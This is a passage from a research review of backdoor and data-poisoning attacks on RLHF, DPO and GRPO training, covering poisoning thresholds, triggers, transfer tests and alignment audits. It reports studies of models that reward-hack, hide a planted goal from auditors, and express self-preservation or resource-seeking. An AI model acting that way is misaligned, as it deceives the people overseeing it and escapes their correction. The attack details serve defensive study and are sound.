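Rando and Tramèr trained 7B and 13B LLaMA-2 policies on the scores of their poisoned 7B reward models. They took 224 random test prompts, made a copy of each with SUDO at the end, and had the policies answer both versions. They then removed SUDO from the prompts and used a clean reward model to score the answers for harmlessness, so that any difference in score came from the answers alone.

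Policies of both sizes began to give more harmful answers to triggered prompts when the poisoning rate reached 5%, and the effect was stronger at 10%. Without poisoning, adding SUDO to a prompt made no difference. The reward model was much easier to corrupt, as a poisoning rate of 0.5% was enough to make it wrong on most triggered pairs.

They suggest that RLHF resists poisoning because it tolerates the label noise that often comes from disagreement among human annotators. That explanation does not fit the reward model's results very well. Tolerance of bad labels should protect the reward model, which learns from them directly, yet at 4% poisoning the trigger already reversed about 91% of its rankings. The resistance must come mostly from the later stage, where the policy has to write harmful answers before the reward model can reward them.

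The exact threshold is less certain than the gap between the two stages. When the poisoning rate rose from 4% to 5%, the reward model's triggered accuracy fell only from 30.4% to 28.2%, and the number of triggered prompts in PPO rose from about 1,700 to 2,130. Neither change is large enough to explain why the backdoor appeared so suddenly. Rando and Tramèr published one set of results for each rate, so the threshold might have been 4% or 6% in another run.

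Two changes made the attack work at 3%. One was training the policy for two passes over the prompts instead of one, although the resulting backdoor was weaker than the one at 5%. Two passes at 3% expose the policy to about 2,550 triggered prompts, which is more than in a single pass at 5%. Rando and Tramèr conclude that the poisoning rate matters more than the number of triggered prompts. But the two runs also used different reward models. The one trained at 3% reversed about 74% of its rankings when the trigger was added, compared with about 95% for the one trained at 5%, so the policy at 3% received a less consistent signal.

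The other change was to poison only the most harmful conversations about murder. The resulting policy gave harmful answers to triggered prompts about murder, but much less often to triggered prompts on other subjects. In contrast, the reward models poisoned on a single topic had reversed their rankings across many kinds of harm. A backdoor can therefore be narrower in the policy than in the reward model, probably because the policy was trained with the trigger only on prompts about murder. An assessor who tested such a policy on a general set of harmful requests could easily underestimate the backdoor.

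The policies' average harmlessness score on clean prompts stayed the same as poisoning increased, but the published examples show that this is a weak check. In several of them, both policies trained with 10% poisoning answered clean prompts with only an ellipsis, and a harmlessness score doesn't distinguish an empty reply from a refusal. Even the unpoisoned policies often wrote only a few words, and Rando and Tramèr acknowledge that their training sometimes produced useless text. An assessor should therefore also measure helpfulness before concluding that a policy behaves normally without the trigger.

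### When poisoned scores alone did not transfer

In more recent experiments by Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), a poisoned reward model had almost no effect unless someone had also poisoned the policy's earlier fine-tuning. Their paper, *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, studied attacks on several stages of training at once, using Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The trigger was an ordinary English sentence at the end of the prompt.

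They first fine-tuned each model on 20,000 general instructions and 4,500 harmful requests paired with refusals. In the poisoned version, they added the trigger to 2% of the harmful requests (90 examples, or 0.4% of the fine-tuning data) and replaced their refusals with harmful answers. This was enough to make the model comply with more than 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger, while it still refused nearly all of those without it.

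Next they trained reward models on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, with and without reversed labels on triggered prompts. They then ran PPO on the same prompts with β = 0.3. The table shows how often the final policies complied with triggered harmful requests.

| Fine-tuning data | Reward model | Compliance with the trigger after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| 2% poisoned | Clean | Near zero |
| Clean | 5% poisoned | Near zero |
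| 2% poisoned | 5% poisoned | High for the larger models, near zero for Qwen3 1.7B |

Sanderson and colleagues call this pattern the "single-attacker illusion" because a developer who tests each kind of poisoning separately would consider both harmless. The pattern arises because a model fine-tuned to refuse harmful requests rarely writes anything that the poisoned reward model would reward. After poisoned fine-tuning, the model already complies whenever the trigger appears, so the reward model only has to reinforce that behavior.

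The paper contradicts itself about which model the middle row describes. The near-zero success rate for poisoning the reward model alone comes from a chart comparing different combinations of poisoning. The chart is captioned as Qwen3 1.7B and shows the combined attack largely succeeding. But the text says Qwen3 1.7B was "entirely resistant" to the combined attack, and a separate plot shows no effect on it even with 10% of the comparisons poisoned. The caption is therefore probably wrong, and the chart probably shows one of the larger models. Results for Llama 3 8B independently support the main finding, since the score distributions for triggered and untriggered answers differ only when both the fine-tuning data and the comparisons were poisoned.

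An experiment with two different triggers supports the same conclusion. Sanderson and colleagues poisoned Llama's fine-tuning data with one trigger and 3% of its comparisons with another, as two attackers unaware of each other might do. After PPO, the fine-tuning trigger had no measurable effect on the scores of the policy's answers, and the comparison trigger had almost none. Poisoning both stages helped the attack only when they used the same trigger.

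They also conclude that clean training deactivates the fine-tuning backdoor rather than removing it, because compliance is high when the reward model is poisoned. However, the clean and poisoned PPO runs both started from the same fine-tuned model, which still had its backdoor. The comparison therefore shows that a poisoned reward model can preserve an existing backdoor, but not that the backdoor survives clean training.

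Another of their experiments tests more directly whether the backdoor is removed or only deactivated, and the result favors removal. They inserted a stage of clean DPO between the poisoned fine-tuning and PPO with a poisoned reward model. The clean DPO largely suppressed the backdoor, and PPO with the poisoned reward model did not restore it. The same happened with Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B. When they also poisoned the DPO stage, the backdoor remained in the final policy.

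Clean DPO does not block every backdoor. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, it left the success rate of a backdoor planted during pretraining essentially unchanged, and GRPO lowered it only slightly in some cases. One likely reason for the difference from Sanderson and colleagues' result is that their comparisons taught the model to refuse harmful requests, the same behavior their backdoor undermined. Comparisons that don't involve the planted behavior would do less to remove it.

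Sanderson and colleagues did not test GRPO, which they consider robust to poisoned preferences because it uses rewards that a program can check. That holds only for checked rewards. GRPO can also use a learned reward model, as in several of the training runs described earlier, and poisoned comparisons can then affect the policy just as they do with PPO. Even with checked rewards, another kind of backdoor is possible, which *Backdoors in RLVR* describes.

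### Do the two results conflict?

Rando and Tramèr report success with 5% of comparisons poisoned, but Sanderson and colleagues report almost none at the same rate. Differences in the earlier fine-tuning explain most of this apparent conflict. Rando and Tramèr fine-tuned their models on the preferred responses from the poisoned dataset. At a 5% rate, those responses included about 2,130 harmful answers to prompts ending in SUDO, more than 20 times the 90 harmful examples that Sanderson and colleagues used. Rando and Tramèr's main experiments therefore belong in the last row of the table above, where the attack also worked for Sanderson and colleagues.

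| | Rando and Tramèr | Sanderson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | LLaMA-2, 7B and 13B | Llama 3 8B; Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 8B |
| Trigger | The word SUDO | An ordinary English sentence |
| Harmful examples in fine-tuning | About 2,130 at the 5% rate | 90 at the 2% rate |
| Reversed comparisons at the 5% rate | About 2,130 | About 2,130 |
| Source of test prompts | Dataset used for the comparisons and PPO | Dataset used for the fine-tuning refusals |
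| Number of test prompts | 224 | 250 |
| Main measure | Score from a clean reward model | Share of harmful requests answered, by inspection |

A disagreement remains because Rando and Tramèr state in a footnote that their attack also works when the fine-tuning data is benign. The footnote gives no figures or poisoning rate. It might refer to a 10% poisoning rate, in which case both findings could be true.

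The starting models may also explain part of the difference. Sanderson and colleagues fine-tuned their starting models on thousands of explicit refusals. Rando and Tramèr used the preferred responses from Anthropic's data, which are often only the less harmful of two poor answers, and PPO with a clean reward model still made their models considerably more harmless. Rando and Tramèr's policies therefore probably wrote more harmful answers at the start of PPO. With 2,130 triggered prompts and one answer to each, a policy that complies with one harmful request in ten produces about 213 harmful answers for the poisoned reward model to reinforce, compared with an average of 0.2 for a policy that complies with one in 10,000. No one has tested this explanation by varying how often the starting model refuses.

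The choice of test prompts may have made transfer harder to show in the newer experiments. Sanderson and colleagues took their test requests from the dataset behind the fine-tuning refusals, while the triggered prompts in PPO came from Anthropic's dataset. A backdoor learned only during PPO would have had to work on unfamiliar requests to count as a success. Rando and Tramèr, by contrast, took their test prompts from the same dataset as their PPO prompts.

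The triggers and measures differ too. SUDO almost never occurs in ordinary prompts, but a natural sentence shares words with many clean prompts, so it may be harder for a reward model to isolate. Sanderson and colleagues do not report their reward models' triggered accuracy, so when poisoning only the comparisons fails, it is unclear how much of the failure comes from the reward model and how much from the policy. Their success rate also counts any affirmative reply as compliance, even an offer to help that contains no harmful information. A clean reward model's score is more sensitive to harmful detail but has no clear threshold for a successful attack.

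The most useful follow-up would repeat Rando and Tramèr's experiment with clean fine-tuning data, at poisoning rates of 5% and 10%, and report both the reward model's triggered accuracy and the policy's behavior. Until then, the safest reading is that a poisoned reward model can preserve and strengthen a behavior the policy already has, but may or may not be able to create a new one.

### Favored mentions and best-of-N

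The closest measured example of a response-side pattern spreading through training comes from Baumgärtner and colleagues, whose reward models favored positive or negative mentions of companies and groups. They trained an 11-billion-parameter FLAN-T5 policy for three rounds. In each round, the policy wrote 32 responses to each prompt and learned from the one with the highest score. They called an attack successful if the share of prompts whose top-ranked response contained the intended mention kept rising and ended at 10% or more. Of 24 combinations of target, tone and dataset, 18 succeeded. Five of the six failures ended at 3% or less, and all five involved negative mentions.

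The attack's success depended on how often the policy already mentioned the target. It worked whenever the fine-tuned model made the intended mention in more than 5.3% of its responses before the first round of selection. At that rate, 82.5% of 32-response samples contain at least one such mention for the reward model to pick. The poisoned fine-tuning data had contributed to these mentions. Baumgärtner and colleagues infer that poisoning the reward model alone would probably work only for targets that a clean model already mentions about that often.

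The reward model had a similar threshold. For the policy to inherit the backdoor, the reward model generally had to prefer the poisoned response to the original preferred one in at least 82.8% of test pairs. The one exception was negative mentions of Coca-Cola, where a policy trained with a reward model at 71.4% still produced the mention for 11.2% of prompts after three rounds. These thresholds come from 24 experiments with one policy, so they are rough guides for other models.

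The highest reported results, in which the target was mentioned for at least 95% of prompts, count only the response that the poisoned reward model ranked first. A single response from the policy might mention the target much less often. If each response had only a 9% chance of mentioning it, at least one of 32 responses would do so about 95% of the time. To find out what ordinary users will see, a tester must therefore measure single responses without the reward model's selection.

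Baumgärtner and colleagues partly separated the policy's behavior from the poisoned reward model's selection by having a clean reward model choose among the same responses. After fine-tuning and the first round, the clean model rarely chose the available responses that mentioned the target. It chose them more often only once most of the policy's responses mentioned the target. In those cases, the policy itself had clearly changed. The test does not show what would have happened if they had trained the policy with the clean reward model from the start, because the later responses came from policies already trained on the poisoned model's choices.

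### Poisoned comparisons without a reward model

With DPO, the attacker does not have to wait for the policy to write a harmful answer. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, tested how much this helps, using the same harmlessness data and kind of backdoor as Rando and Tramèr. They conclude that poisoning 0.5% of the data is enough with DPO, while PPO requires at least 4%. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the policies' answers to 200 triggered prompts on a scale from 1 to 5. The table gives the average ratings for Llama 2 7B after five passes over the data.

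| Poisoning rate | Randomly chosen pairs | Pairs chosen for their influence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 |

The 0.5% figure applies only to pairs that the attacker selected using a policy trained on clean data. With random pairs, a rate of 0.5% or 1% had no more effect than 0.1%, and the harmfulness rating did not rise until the rate reached 4%. That rate is close to the PPO threshold found by Rando and Tramèr, who also used random pairs. The selected pairs also took time to work, and at 0.5% the rating was only 2.09 after two passes.

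Pathmanathan and colleagues found almost no overlap between the most influential pairs for Llama 2 and those for Mistral or Gemma, so an attacker would need access to a model similar to the victim's to identify them. Backdoors became more effective with more passes over the training data and a smaller β. Anyone comparing two DPO results should therefore check both settings before attributing a difference to the data.

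Sanderson and colleagues ran DPO and PPO on the same dataset with the same trigger. With DPO alone, poisoning a random 2% of the pairs produced a 100% success rate in Qwen3 1.7B, while poisoning 5% of the reward model's comparisons had almost no effect on the model trained with PPO. This is better evidence that DPO is more vulnerable to poisoning, but the comparison is still uneven because they used a β of 0.1 for DPO and 0.3 for PPO, updated all the weights in DPO but only a small set of added weights in PPO, and probably measured the PPO result on a different model.

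They also report that splitting an attack across two stages works better than poisoning the same total percentage in one. With DPO alone, poisoning 1.5% of the pairs gave a success rate of 92.8%, while poisoning 0.5% of the refusal examples and 1% of the pairs gave 100%. Because the two datasets differ greatly in size, the split attack changed about 450 examples and the DPO attack about 640, so the advantage of splitting is larger than the equal percentages suggest.

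A policy can learn a poisoned preference without consistently acting on it. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (October 2026) measured both in its DPO experiment on negative views of AI. Before training, Pythia-2.8B assigned the attacker's response a higher probability than the competing response in 6.5% of the poisoned training pairs. After training, it did so in 98.7%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share rose from 1.3% to 99.6%. On new prompts about AI, however, only 30% of Pythia's responses and 7% of Qwen's took a negative stance, up from 1% for each model before training.

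This may be partly because DPO rewards only the difference between the probabilities of two responses. Suppose that training raises the probability of the attacker's response from 10⁻⁶⁰ to 10⁻⁵⁸ and lowers that of its rival from 10⁻⁵⁰ to 10⁻⁶². The attacker's response is now 10,000 times as likely as its rival, but the model will almost never write either one. Its actual output depends on how training changed the probabilities of all the other possible responses.

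The experiment cannot show how much of the gap has this cause, because the preference test used pairs that the models had trained on, while the generation test used new prompts. Some of the learned preference may have been memorized and might not have carried over even to ranking new pairs. Testing the models' preferences on new pairs would have separated the two explanations. Each model also had only one run.

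*LLM Hypnosis* (2025), which studies how users can plant false knowledge in a model through their feedback, reports a smaller gap. After DPO on 2,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned, the planted content appeared in 11% of multiple-choice answers and 5% of open-ended responses. Tests based on multiple-choice questions or on ranking given responses may therefore overestimate how often users will encounter the backdoor's effects.

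### A test for transfer

A tester with a suspect reward model should first check how the policy behaved before reinforcement learning. If the trigger already changed its behavior then, any backdoor in the final policy may have come from earlier training data, with the reward model only preserving it. The best design trains four policies, one for each pairing of a suspect or clean starting model with a suspect or clean reward model. If the budget allows only two, the tester should start both from the same model and train one with each reward model. All runs should use the same prompts, β and number of steps.

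If the policy is never exposed to the trigger during training, the test can't show whether it would have learned from it. The tester can therefore add the suspected trigger to a fixed share of the training prompts, such as 5%, in every run. This measures whether the backdoor can transfer to the policy under favorable conditions. To find out whether it would transfer in the developer's own system, the tester must also train with the developer's actual prompts.

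After training, each policy should answer every test prompt with and without the trigger. Some prompts should resemble those used in reinforcement learning and others come from elsewhere, since the backdoor may work on only one subject. The tester should remove the trigger before scoring the answers and must not score them with the suspect reward model. Someone should also read a sample of the answers to catch any that are empty or that promise help without giving it.

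The quantity to report is the extra effect of the trigger in the policy trained on the suspect scores:

transfer effect = [rate(suspect, trigger) − rate(suspect, no trigger)] − [rate(clean, trigger) − rate(clean, no trigger)]

Suppose the policy trained with the suspect reward model gives harmful answers to 12% of triggered prompts and 3% of the others, while the clean policy gives them to 5% and 2%. The gaps are 9 and 3 percentage points, so the transfer effect is 6 points. With 250 prompts in each group, the standard error of this effect is about 2.8 points if the groups are independent, so the evidence is only moderate. With 1,000 prompts in each group, the standard error falls to 1.4 points.

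The tester should sample several answers to each prompt. Rando and Tramèr used greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token and so gives only one answer per prompt. A policy that complies with 30% probability could appear clean on every prompt under that test. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* reports only whether any of 32 answers succeeded, which can make compliance look more frequent than it is. A policy that complies 1% of the time would be counted as complying on 27.5% of prompts. The tester should report the rate per answer alongside either figure.

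Counting how often a response-side trigger appears in the policy's answers may miss an early change. If training raises the trigger's probability from one in a million to one in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 answers will probably not contain it. A tester with access to the weights can instead take fixed responses that contain the trigger and compare their probabilities under the starting and trained policies. A hundredfold rise would be obvious, provided the probabilities of similar responses without the trigger did not rise as much.

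Testers should repeat these measurements at several checkpoints, because a backdoor may appear late or fade, and a negative result applies only to the amount of training tested. Rando and Tramèr's attack at a 3% poisoning rate succeeded only with a second pass over the prompts, so a test after the first pass would have found no backdoor. Sanderson and colleagues tested their three-stage policies after 2,500, 5,000 and 7,500 steps of PPO and saw clear differences at the later checkpoints.

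Finally, the tester should repeat the whole procedure with different random seeds, since transfer can depend on whether the policy happens to write a rewarded response early in training. Using more test prompts does not reduce this uncertainty between runs. If none of five independent runs shows the backdoor, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that it would appear in fewer than 45% of such runs. Ten clean runs would lower that limit to 26%.

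## When poisoned rewards produce a policy with a hidden conditional objective

A policy that inherits a backdoor may have learned only a fixed reaction, such as complying with harmful requests whenever the trigger appears. A worse possibility is that it has learned a hidden conditional objective, meaning that it pursues one aim when a condition holds and another otherwise, and its ordinary behavior gives no sign of the first. No published study of poisoned rewards has shown such an objective. Several experiments come close in some respects, but each result has a simpler explanation.

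### Telling an aim from a fixed reaction

Suppose a company uses a policy to place its orders, and a trigger makes the policy favor one supplier. If the policy has learned a fixed reaction, it recommends that supplier whenever the trigger appears. If it has learned an aim, the trigger makes it try to get orders to that supplier. For example, when a user asks only for a comparison of delivery times, it might overstate a rival's. Having an aim here means choosing different actions in different situations to bring about the same result, and doesn't imply consciousness.

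The reward does not determine which of the two policies training produces. If a backdoored reward model adds 4 points to every recommendation of the supplier when the trigger is present, both policies earn the bonus on every training task that a recommendation can complete, and they differ only in situations that training did not cover.

| Change to the test | Fixed reaction | Conditional objective |
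|---|---|---|
| Give the policy a new kind of task | The usual response appears, or none does | Different actions lead to the same result |
| Block the usual means | The policy repeats the failed action or stops | It finds another route |
| Make the usual action backfire | The policy does it anyway | It avoids the action |
| Give it a task with several steps | Steps change independently | Early steps prepare for later ones |

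The most informative change is to make the usual action backfire. Changing the task is less informative because a broad habit can also carry over to new tasks. For example, the prompt could include a rule that the company automatically rejects any supplier the assistant recommends. If the policy still recommends the favored supplier, it is probably reacting to the trigger regardless of the result.

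A policy may also fail these tests because it lacks the ability to find another route. The tester should therefore start by instructing a copy of the policy to pursue the suspected aim, with the trigger left out of the prompt, and keep only the tasks on which the copy succeeds. The tester should also run the same tests on a policy trained with a clean reward model as a control.

Rando and Tramèr's policies gave harmful answers to triggered requests on many subjects, but each request supplied the goal, and the policy answered it in a single response. A trigger that only stopped the policy from refusing would produce the same results. Sanderson and colleagues found that a poisoned reward model could preserve a backdoor from earlier fine-tuning, but they also measured only answers to harmful requests.

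### Backdoors through checked answers

*Backdoors in RLVR*, published in April 2026, provides the best evidence that reinforcement learning can produce a broad triggered behavior. The attacker only adds prompts to the training data, and doesn't change the program that checks the answers or any reward model. These prompts combine a checkable problem with a harmful request, so a policy that refuses also loses the reward for the problem. Training therefore rewards compliance, even though the program still rewards only correct answers.

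The researchers added 200 such prompts to training sets of 8,000 to 13,000 problems in mathematics, science and programming. They used GRPO to train five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. With the trigger, the poisoned policies gave harmful responses in 60.5% to 76.3% of cases, compared with 10.7% to 25.8% for the same models trained on clean data. The average difference is about 54 percentage points. The paper reports an average increase of 73%, which its main results table does not support. The poisoned policies did about as well as the clean ones on ordinary problems and were about as safe without the trigger.

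Adding clean data made little difference if the number of poisoned prompts stayed the same. This agrees with the finding that backdoors in pretraining and supervised fine-tuning require a near-constant number of poisoned examples, although the result here again concerns a policy, not a reward model.

The researchers also tested the trigger on harmful tasks for AI agents and harmful programming, neither of which the poisoned prompts covered. They compared the policy with one that had learned the backdoor through supervised fine-tuning on 200 examples.

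| Model | Harmful responses, familiar kinds of request | Harmful responses, new kinds of task |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.9% | 21.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 78.8% | 38.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 68.9% | 81.9% |

The backdoor from reinforcement learning was slightly weaker on familiar requests but spread much further. The exact figures are uncertain because the paper attributes them to the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, but the starting rate of 13.9% is the one it gives elsewhere for the 7-billion-parameter model.

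The researchers explain the difference by saying that supervised training teaches particular answers, while reinforcement learning strengthens many kinds of harmful response that the model already gave occasionally. This explanation does not require the policy to have an aim. The policy did show the triggered behavior on new tasks, but the harmful request again supplied the goal, and nobody tested whether the policy would change its methods to reach it.

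Longer reasoning did not weaken the backdoor in a small reasoning model. The attack succeeded in 83% of cases with fewer than 500 tokens of reasoning and in 87% with more than 1,500. The harmful content tended to come at the end of the longer reasoning chains, but the experiment does not show that the earlier steps prepared for it.

The attack's trigger is a long set of instructions, which is easier to detect than a single word, and the researchers have made the attack work only for harmful compliance. They also compared it with poisoned RLHF, which required them to corrupt both the reward model's data and the policy's prompts and gave the weakest backdoor of the three training methods tested.

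### Why GRPO is not immune to poisoned comparisons

The claim by Sanderson and colleagues that GRPO is robust to poisoned preferences holds only when a program checks the answers, because GRPO is a training method that works the same way with any source of scores. As *Backdoors in RLVR* writes it, GRPO calculates an advantage for each response, which determines how strongly training reinforces it:

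A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here r_i is the reward for response i, and the mean and standard deviation cover all the responses to the same prompt.

Suppose a policy writes four responses to a harmful request that contains the trigger. Three refuse and one complies. A poisoned reward model scores the refusals at −1 and the harmful answer at 3. The mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 2, so the harmful answer gets an advantage of 1.5 and each refusal gets −0.5. A checking program that gave rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1 would produce the same advantages and therefore the same update.

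Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale of the rewards. If four responses would otherwise have equal scores, a planted bonus of 0.1 on one of them gives it an advantage of 1.5, just as a bonus of 4 would. Real scores vary more, which weakens the effect of a small bonus. An assessor should still compare a suspected bonus with the usual spread of scores within a group, because a bonus that looks negligible in points may change the advantages substantially.

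The Beam developers and Tiwari et al. both used GRPO with learned rewards. But no published experiment appears to have used GRPO with a reward model that contains a planted trigger, so it is unknown how strongly the trigger would transfer to the policy.

### Planted behavior that grows under honest rewards

Reinforcement learning can also strengthen a conditional behavior when the rewards have not been poisoned. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (November 2026), researchers used supervised fine-tuning to plant a behavior in Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5, then ran GRPO with clean data and an unaltered reward. The behavior appeared in 0–0.2% of responses before reinforcement learning and in 40–98% of responses to training prompts afterward. On prompts from other datasets, the rate reached 13–30%.

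The behavior grew because responses with it earned more reward than those without it. The researchers expect behavior unrelated to the reward not to grow, and behavior that lowers the reward to shrink. The behavior must also be strong enough at the start of training to grow. When the researchers repeated the same 600 training steps on a model fine-tuned on fewer poisoned examples, the behavior did not grow.

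A test before or early in reinforcement learning could easily miss the problem. In one Qwen3-8B run, none of the policy's responses to training prompts showed the behavior during the first 144 steps, but nearly all did by step 300. The assessor therefore needs to test the final policy, whatever the results from earlier checkpoints.

The researchers also planted a version that depended on a trigger, choosing one that seldom fired by mistake. During reinforcement learning, Qwen3-8B's rate of the behavior on new prompts with the trigger rose from about 1% to 30%, while its rate without the trigger stayed at zero. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached about 73% with the trigger and stayed around 7% without it. Honest rewards can therefore strengthen a hidden behavior without making it more common when the trigger is absent. The researchers measured how often one planted behavior occurred, so the results don't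 show whether either policy would have sought the same result by other means.

### When a policy's own answers bias the comparisons

Developers often collect comparisons between responses written by the model they are about to train. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee showed in *Alignment Tampering* (2026) how this can strengthen an unwanted habit without anyone changing a label. If the responses with the habit are also better in other ways, annotators will prefer them, and the labels do not record why.

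Hahm and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B so that when a prompt contained "can you", it wrote either a good answer that mentioned "AI" or a poor answer that did not. GPT-4.1 then ranked four responses to each of 5,120 prompts by helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst responses formed a comparison pair. Only the winner mentioned AI in 41% of these pairs, and only the loser did in 0.12%. In a survey that used human raters, the figures were 36% and 1.3%.

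The reward model trained on the comparisons learned to favor the word "AI" itself. In new pairs with otherwise similar content, it preferred the response that mentioned AI 77% of the time. GPT-4.1, which had supplied the rankings, preferred the response without the word in 79% of such pairs. PPO raised the share of the policy's responses that mentioned AI from 19% to 100%, and DPO had the same effect.

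Before PPO, the policy mentioned AI in 42% of responses with the trigger, 12% without it, and 19% overall, which implies that only about a quarter of the test prompts contained the trigger. After PPO, the overall rate was 100%, so the policy mentioned AI with or without the trigger. This is nearly the opposite of a hidden conditional objective. The reward model had learned a bonus for a word in the response, and that bonus applied to every prompt.

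Hahm and colleagues also tested whether the biased comparisons could affect policies that had never learned the habit. They trained new reward models on the comparisons and used them in PPO on two clean policies. The share of responses that mentioned AI rose from 10.0% to 21.4% with Qwen3-4B, but only from 11.0% to 15.0% with Llama-3.2-3B. If they used the same 500 test prompts as in their other experiments, the Llama increase is barely distinguishable from chance. The Qwen increase is better evidence that biased comparisons alone can strengthen a behavior, although the policy already showed that behavior before PPO.

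When Hahm and colleagues mixed biased comparisons into Anthropic's dataset, a 5% share was enough for best-of-N selection to increase the habit of mentioning AI about as much as the fully biased data did. Selection with four outside reward models that did not favor the word also increased the habit, because the responses that mentioned AI were better. Replacing a suspect reward model with a clean one would therefore not solve this problem. The habit did not grow when responses with and without it were about equally good.

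Hahm and colleagues repeated the best-of-N experiment with nine other habits, and all nine became more common. Three of the habits were expressing self-preservation, a desire for resources and a desire for better reasoning. The researchers call these instrumental goals because they would help an AI system achieve many other goals. But the experiment used a language model to measure only what the selected responses expressed. Best-of-N selection does not change the policy, and the researchers did not test whether the policy would act to protect itself or acquire anything.

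Hahm and colleagues created the link between quality and habit on purpose. It is still unclear whether ordinary training produces such links strongly enough to matter. An assessor can look for them by checking whether responses with a suspected habit are preferred mainly because they are better in other ways. Rewriting responses to add or remove only the habit separates its effect from that of quality.

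### A model trained to hide its aim

The closest example of a hidden aim connected with rewards comes from Marks and colleagues at Anthropic. In March 2025, they described a model that they had trained to exploit known biases of reward models and to hide that it was doing so. A single aim of this kind could explain many seemingly unrelated habits, because a reward model would score them all highly. However, the researchers planted the aim deliberately rather than through a poisoned reward model, and it was not conditional on a secret trigger.

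Marks and colleagues used the model in an auditing game, in which investigators try to find out what is wrong with a model. Human research teams played first, and in July 2025 Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported results for an AI agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. A single agent found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised this to 42%, partly because individual agents often fixated on their first hypothesis.

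Success depended on searching the training data and examining the model's internal features. A user who could see only the finished policy's answers could do neither. The figures may also be too high for other models, because Anthropic had used the same game while developing the agent.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, tested auditing on a larger scale. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and not to admit it. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times, and a run counted as successful if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

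The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model. The best additional tool, which used a second model to generate many varied openings for the suspect model to continue, raised the rate to 58.0%. With that tool, the agent succeeded in 83% to 87% of runs on models trained on documents that described the planted behavior. The tool helped much less with models that had learned the behavior from example conversations, and hardly at all when these models had also received the stronger training against confession.

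At these rates, a failed audit is weak evidence that a model is clean. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden behavior of this kind. If a successful audit always leads to a confirmed finding and a clean model never produces one, a failed run with chat alone should lower the estimate only to 39%, and a failed run with the best tool should lower it to 30%. Repeated runs help less than this calculation suggests, since an agent that fails on a model once may fail on it every time. In practice, the assessor also has no answer key for checking the agent's guesses, and the agent would make ten guesses about a clean model too.

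All 56 models learned their behaviors through supervised training. Nobody has measured whether a behavior learned from a poisoned reward is easier or harder to discover.

### From cheating to broader misbehavior

A faulty reward can affect more than the behavior it rewards. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers trained reasoning models with two graders, one that rewarded accurate answers and one that rewarded inaccurate ones. Rewarding inaccurate answers led to misbehavior in other areas, a result known as emergent misalignment. The effect was stronger in models without safety training. The reward was a single number with no information about bad behavior in general, so the researchers suggested that the model already represented such behavior internally.

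Anthropic's November 2025 study found a similar effect with reward hacking, in which a policy earns a reward by exploiting a loophole instead of doing the task. Models that learned to cheat on coding tasks in Anthropic's production training environments also misbehaved on unrelated tests. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley et al., 2026) reports that later safety training removed the misbehavior in tests that resembled ordinary chats, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent. Telling models during training that cheating was acceptable reduced the broader misbehavior by 75% to 90%.

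Attempts to repeat the result with open models have had mixed outcomes. Some Olmo and GPT-OSS models that learned to cheat also misbehaved more on a few of Anthropic's tests, but the effect varied between models and training runs. In other experiments, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B learned many ways to cheat but showed almost no misbehavior on nearly all of those tests. These two models found the loopholes on their own, while the Olmo and GPT-OSS models first read about them in prompts or training documents. That difference might explain the results, but the experiments also used different tasks and training settings.

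Other studies cover parts of the same question. In *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues used supervised training on demonstrations of low-stakes cheating. Their models then cheated in new ways, and some also misbehaved more broadly. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), researchers trained a model on about 56,000 documents that presented cheating as compatible with good behavior, then on 103 coding problems with faulty tests. A version of the environment without loopholes served as a control. The documents did not prevent broader misbehavior. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) found that training a model to have a good character did not stop it from learning to cheat, but that result does not cover broader misbehavior.

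These experiments show that a reward can change behavior it never scored, and that safety training can leave the change in place only in certain contexts. They are only indirect evidence about planted triggers, because the faulty reward applied throughout the affected training tasks and no attacker chose a secret condition. Broad misbehavior also does not imply an aim, since a model can give bad advice on one question and praise a dictator on another without working toward any single result.

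Dubiński and colleagues studied such contexts with supervised training. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mixture of code with security flaws and ordinary helpful conversations, then asked the models eight open questions unrelated to code. When flawed code made up 20% of the training data and the system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22% of the time and GPT-4.1 did so 31% of the time. Without that instruction, the rates stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even with up to 90% flawed code.

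The models had learned to associate misbehavior with a formatting instruction that resembled the flawed examples, though nobody had planted it as a trigger. Something similar could happen to a policy trained on a backdoored reward model. If the policy earns rewards for harmful answers only when the trigger is present, the trigger might come to activate many kinds of misbehavior beyond the harmful compliance the attacker intended. Tests limited to harmful requests would then miss most of this misbehavior.

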